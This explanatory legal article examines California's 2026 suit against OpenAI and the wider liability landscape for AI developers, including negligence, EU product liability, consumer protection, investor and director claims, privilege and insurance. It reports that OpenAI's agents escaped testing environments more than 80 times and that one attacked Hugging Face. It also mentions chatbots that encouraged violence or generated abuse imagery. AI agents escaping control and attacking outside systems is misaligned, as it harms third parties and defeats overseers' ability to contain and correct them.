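California filed People v. OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face and other escapes by OpenAI's agents. It was the first lawsuit by a state over these cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Attorney General Bonta had served the company with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

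In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but in practice removed safeguards from experimental models, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

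OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. California also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

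California says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in its August technical report, OpenAI said its own staff found the link and then told Hugging Face. Logs and emails should settle which account is right, and the answer could matter a good deal to how a judge views OpenAI's monitoring.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its disclosure framework, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

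### What the state has to prove

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state can win by proving any one of these:

- **Fraudulent:** OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI intended this or that anyone relied on the statements.
- **Unfair:** Courts use several tests. One weighs the harm a practice causes against its benefits.
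- **Unlawful:** OpenAI broke another law, such as one against unauthorised access to computers.

The state's simplest argument is probably the alleged gap between OpenAI's assurances and its practice, because the state can compare dated statements with dated logs. OpenAI could answer that its statements described the safeguards in its released products, or that it had openly discussed the limits of its tests.

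To prove public nuisance, California has to show that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, affecting a considerable number of people. The attack directly hit one company, so the state relies on the wider pattern and the danger of future attacks. Courts disagree about how broadly the doctrine applies. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

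Neither claim requires the state to prove that OpenAI had a bad safety culture, but evidence of one would help it show that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack and that similar attacks will follow unless a judge intervenes. For instance, the state could cite OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised in June that the hacking test did not need to stop.

The state wants a court order requiring safer development and testing, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The two named defendants are OpenAI's commercial company and the foundation that controls it. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum penalty would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000. If the judge instead counted one violation for each of a million customers who had seen a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $5 billion.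 California courts counted individual misleading communications in a case over pelvic implants, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million as a result.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* says the state also asked for monetary damages. The complaint's title lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief, which differ from damages because they do not mainly compensate victims. Hugging Face would need its own lawsuit to recover its losses.

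### Why the case does not depend on SB 53

The front page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state had already said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, thinks the governor should have signed his broader earlier bill instead of vetoing it.

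A company can correctly conclude that it has no incident to report under SB 53 and still face a lawsuit over the same event. OpenAI might argue that legislators chose a threshold and that the state should not use a general law to get around it. California courts do block unfair competition claims when another law clearly permits the conduct or bars the claim. But a law that merely leaves something out does not normally block a claim, and SB 53 states that its duties add to any others.

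### Negligence and foreseeable harm

Someone who sues a company for negligence has to show that it owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused their injury. Companies only have to take reasonable care against harms they could foresee, and their safety records are often the best evidence of which harms those were.

In one lawsuit, a woman identified as Doe says she told OpenAI that a stalker was using ChatGPT. She alleges that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but neither followed up nor restricted his account, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If that is true, OpenAI will find it hard to argue it could not have known about the danger. A reply to a complaint can prove that a company received the warning, so whoever sends it should also make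 sure that someone investigates.

Warnings can also come from officials. On 3 December, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about chatbots that had helped or encouraged people to commit gun violence. They asked the companies to have people review high-risk conversations and to refer serious threats to the police or crisis teams, according to WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*. The letters do not bind the companies, but a company that rejects a proposal should record why, because an injured person's lawyer may later ask.

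OpenAI's point that every major lab has the same problem would only partly help it in a negligence case. American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they can still find an entire industry careless. In a well-known 1932 case, a court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most owners at the time did not provide radios.

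Negligence law also leaves some losses uncompensated. In 2019, California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a gas leak drove residents away, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. If an AI agent disabled a payment service for a day, a shop that lost sales might have no negligence claim for the same reason.

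Deployers can be liable for much smaller mistakes. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed in 2024 and awarded him about C$650.

### Lawsuits over harm to chatbot users

Many people who sue AI developers claim both negligence and product liability, which focuses on whether the product was defective. In California, a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Records of safer designs that the company considered and rejected then become very important.

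Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI safety researchers who warned publicly that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and that OpenAI compressed months of safety tests on GPT-4o into a week. If the plaintiff's lawyers can prove this, a jury may see the harm as the result of a choice, which is worse for a company than an oversight.

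OpenAI faces more than 30 lawsuits over the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Reuters. The company calls the shooting a tragedy and says it has strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards. In a separate group of cases over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the amended claims, arguing that they have no basis in established law (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

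These cases raise questions that courts have not settled. A chatbot may not count as a product, its answers may have some protection as speech, and a user's own decision to hurt someone may break the chain of causation. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most claims go ahead in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

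### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage they suffered, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

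Suppose a hospital starts using a new AI system in February 2027 to rank emergency patients. The system ranks a woman too low, and the delay causes permanent injury. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results for similar patients. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

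The court will presume that the system was defective if:

- the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence as ordered;
- the system broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury;
- an obvious malfunction during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use caused the injury.

If the system is so complex that the woman still faces excessive difficulty in proving her case, she may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely, and the court then presumes the rest. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but that will be difficult without good records. For example, it might use saved results from a test on 5,000 patients to show that the system ranked patients like her correctly.

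Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects later caused by software updates or by the lack of a security update they should have provided. They cannot use contract terms to remove their liability to the injured person. The hospital would normally be liable as a manufacturer only if it had substantially modified the system, but the woman could still sue it for negligence under national law.

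The directive covers damage to property, loss of data and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. But it excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for those purposes, so it would have been little help to a company in Hugging Face's position.

### Consumer protection suits and the FTC inquiry

Consumer protection law appeals to American states because they can often act on a misleading statement without proving that it injured a particular person. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own state's court. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states shared lawyers and that large passages of their complaints were identical. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer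 Laws*, write that the states' common theory is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT.

Eight separate cases could produce different rulings, since a court in one state might accept an argument that a court in another rejects. OpenAI could have to defend the same design decision under several legal standards.

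Some states have also sued executives. Florida's June complaint against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, combines claims of deceptive practices with negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and nuisance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. The Florida Attorney General's Office wants to hold Altman personally liable for what it calls reckless and wilful conduct. In its announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*, the office alleges that he and the company disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside OpenAI. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

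In the latest state case, filed on 1 December, New Mexico sued xAI and Elon Musk over sexual images, including images of children, that it says the Grok chatbot generated. The state alleges that they released Grok without adequate safeguards despite repeated warnings from employees, testers and users. It seeks $5,000 for each wilful violation, according to Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). Virginia and Oregon had sued the week before. Musk said in January that he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had generated. If employees sent him warnings about such images, the court's finding on wilfulness could depend on those warnings.

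Private organisations have turned to the same Californian law as Bonta. In November, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking for court orders to change the companies' practices (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Unlike the attorney general, private claimants have to show that they lost money or property. An organisation can sometimes do this by showing that it diverted staff and funds to deal with the problem.

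The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, an official confirmed on 30 September (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek an order that lasts for many years, and breaking that order can cost the company more than $50,000 per violation.

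Companies that sell AI to other organisations can face consumer protection claims too. In 2024 Pieces Technologies, which sells AI to hospitals, settled with Texas over the very low error rates it had advertised, though it denied wrongdoing. A company that publishes an error rate should keep a record of the test that produced it, including what counted as an error, and withdraw the figure if a new version performs differently.

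### Statements to investors

Investors who sue for fraud in the United States generally have to show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that they lost money because of it. Courts often dismiss claims based on phrases such as "we take safety seriously" because they are too vague to mislead anyone. A specific false statement, such as that an independent body tests every model, is riskier.

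Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the US securities regulator's charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Warnings about future risks can also mislead if the event has already happened. Alphabet, Google's parent company, left its risk disclosures unchanged in 2018 although senior managers had learned from an internal memo about a flaw that exposed users' data. An appeals court let investors sue over this, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Before telling investors that its agents "could" escape from a test, an AI company should check whether any already have.

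### When directors are personally at risk

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. People call these Caremark claims, after a 1996 case. Shareholders have to prove one of two things:

- the directors made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for receiving information about important risks;
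- they set one up but consciously ignored it, for instance by disregarding clear warnings.

These shareholder claims usually fail because shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. They also need specific facts that support an allegation of bad faith before they can demand the company's emails.

Shareholders suing directors have a better chance when the board neglected a risk central to the business. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The company followed food safety regulations. Managers had received troubling test results, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to report such results. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed.

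A Delaware judge reached a similar decision about Boeing in 2021. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the first 737 MAX crash, and it depended on whatever managers chose to tell it. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. No court found at trial in either case that the directors had acted in bad faith.

Preventing severe harm from frontier models is arguably as central to a company that sells them as food safety is to an ice cream maker. The directors of an accounting firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails can reasonably spend less time on AI.

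Shareholders who sue directors for poor oversight still face a high bar. After hackers used SolarWinds's software to enter its customers' systems, shareholders sued, complaining that the board had received no cybersecurity report for over two years. The judge dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the shareholders had not shown bad faith or tied the board's failure to a breach of law by the company. AI statutes may make it easier to show such a breach. If a board did nothing after learning that its company was breaking the safety framework SB 53 requires it to follow, shareholders could point to a known breach of law rather than just a risky business decision.

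No Delaware court is known to have ruled on directors' oversight of AI safety, so these comparisons are predictions. Still, the practical precautions take little effort or expense. The board can give a committee responsibility for safety, discuss it at fixed intervals, require managers to report serious events, and record its questions and follow-up in the minutes. Since Delaware changed its law in 2025, shareholders who ask to inspect a company's files before suing have mostly been limited to formal records such as minutes and board papers. If those records don't mention safety, shareholders can use the omission as evidence.

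### One internal memo in four kinds of lawsuit

Companies often worry that writing about a danger will hurt them in court. Suppose an engineer sends this memo to her manager: "Agents in our hacking test can reach the internet through a shared service. I think there is a 10% chance that one breaks into another company's systems this quarter. Closing off that access means stopping the test for a week."

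Suppose also that the pause would cost $200,000 and a break-in would cause $20 million of harm. The expected harm is 10% of $20 million, or $2 million, which is ten times the cost of the pause. American judges sometimes use this comparison to decide whether a company was negligent. The table shows how the memo could affect different claims if an agent later broke into another company.

| Claim | If the company fixed the fault and retested | If nobody acted on the memo |
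|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Evidence of reasonable care, even if the agent escaped another way | Evidence that the company foresaw the harm and could have prevented it cheaply |
| Consumer protection | Supports public statements about careful testing | Suggests that those statements were misleading |
| Investor fraud | Helps show that managers believed what they said | Helps show that managers knew the truth |
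| Directors' oversight | Shows that warnings reach people who act on them | Damaging if directors saw it, and also if no system existed to bring it to them |

The company may also have good reasons to disagree with the engineer. Suppose her manager asks a second team to check, and the team finds another barrier that lowers the chance of a break-in to one in 1,000. The expected harm falls to $20,000, so continuing the test could be reasonable. If the manager records the check, the new estimate and the decision, the company has a defence even if the second team was wrong. If he only says "we're fine" in a meeting, the court will have only the engineer's estimate of 10%.

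An engineer who reports a fault can help by separating what she observed from what she infers, giving her evidence and proposing a next step. A description of the fault is easier to investigate than "This is a disaster waiting to happen", and it will look better in court.

### What legal privilege covers

Legal privilege lets a company keep certain communications from the other side in a lawsuit. In the United States, it covers confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. If a manager asked a lawyer whether a fault created a duty to report, the lawyer's answer would normally be privileged.

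Legal privilege would not protect the fault itself from disclosure. Lawyers for an injured company could ask an engineer under oath what she had seen and demand the test logs. Copying a lawyer on an ordinary engineering memo does not make it privileged.

A separate protection covers documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, but not a review that it would have carried out anyway. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One hired a security firm through its lawyers to investigate. A judge ordered Capital One to hand over the firm's report, partly because the bank already had a similar contract with the firm and had shared the report widely for business purposes.

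A company can reduce this problem by running a factual investigation that it expects to disclose and asking its lawyers for separate advice on liability. It should not rely on the same approach in every country. In EU competition investigations, for example, privilege does not cover advice from a company's in-house lawyers.

Legal privilege can also do harm if it keeps a warning from the people who need it. For example, if only the legal department may read an engineer's memo about a fault, the team running the test cannot fix the fault.

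### Does liability make companies write less down?

The objection to relying on liability is that it discourages companies from putting warnings in writing. An employee who knows that a lawyer may one day read her message to a jury might make a phone call instead. The company would then lose information it needs to prevent accidents.

Some evidence supports this worry. The economist Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors cases in which a company had compared the cost of a safety measure with the lives it would save. The analysis did not protect the company, and jurors tended to award more when the company had placed a higher value on each life. This gives companies a reason not to quantify severe risks, even though quantifying them helps boards make better decisions.

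Failing to keep records is also risky. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant records. In a case brought by the games company Epic, a judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chat messages. He allowed the jury to infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's defence, and Google lost in 2023. An AI developer with no record of its tests could also struggle to show that it followed its framework, or to rebut a presumption under the European directive.

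Hospitals offer some evidence that openness need not increase liability. One study found that after the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its mistakes and offering compensation where it was at fault, new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. The study compared the years before and after the change without a control group, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

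Legislators can protect the analysis of an accident without hiding the facts. US law bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports in lawsuits for damages, but people can still obtain much of the underlying factual evidence. A 2005 law gives similar protection to certain safety analyses that hospitals share with specialised organisations, while ordinary patient records remain available to courts. A comparable rule for AI could protect an engineer's analysis of a near miss but not the logs. Without such a rule, companies should expect some employees to censor themselves. Managers can limit this by thanking employees who put warnings in writing and by not letting lawyers discourage them from doing so.

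### Insurance and its exclusions

Companies' existing insurance may not cover these claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional mistakes. It would apply to almost any claim connected with the use of AI.

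Insurers can absorb a large loss at one company more easily than thousands of losses at once. If 5,000 businesses used the same faulty model and each lost $200,000, the losses would total $1 billion, and insurers could not spread the risk in the usual way. Some specialist insurers do sell cover for AI failures, often after testing the system.

An AI exclusion in a directors' policy deserves particular attention because, if it is broad, directors could have to pay a settlement themselves. Insurers paid Boeing's $237.5 million settlement, and Delaware law generally does not let a company pay such a settlement for its directors.

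Companies cannot insure against some costs. California does not allow insurance to cover penalties or restitution in unfair competition cases brought by the attorney general, so OpenAI would have to pay any penalties or restitution in People v. OpenAI from its own funds.

A deployer should ask its broker whether each policy covers the AI tools it uses, including those built into ordinary software, and what happens if an AI agent harms someone outside the company during a test. It also has to answer the insurer's questions accurately. If a company states in its application that it knows of no circumstances likely to lead to a claim, but an engineer's memo had warned of some, the insurer may later try to cancel the policy. Whoever completes the application therefore needs to know which serious warnings are unresolved.
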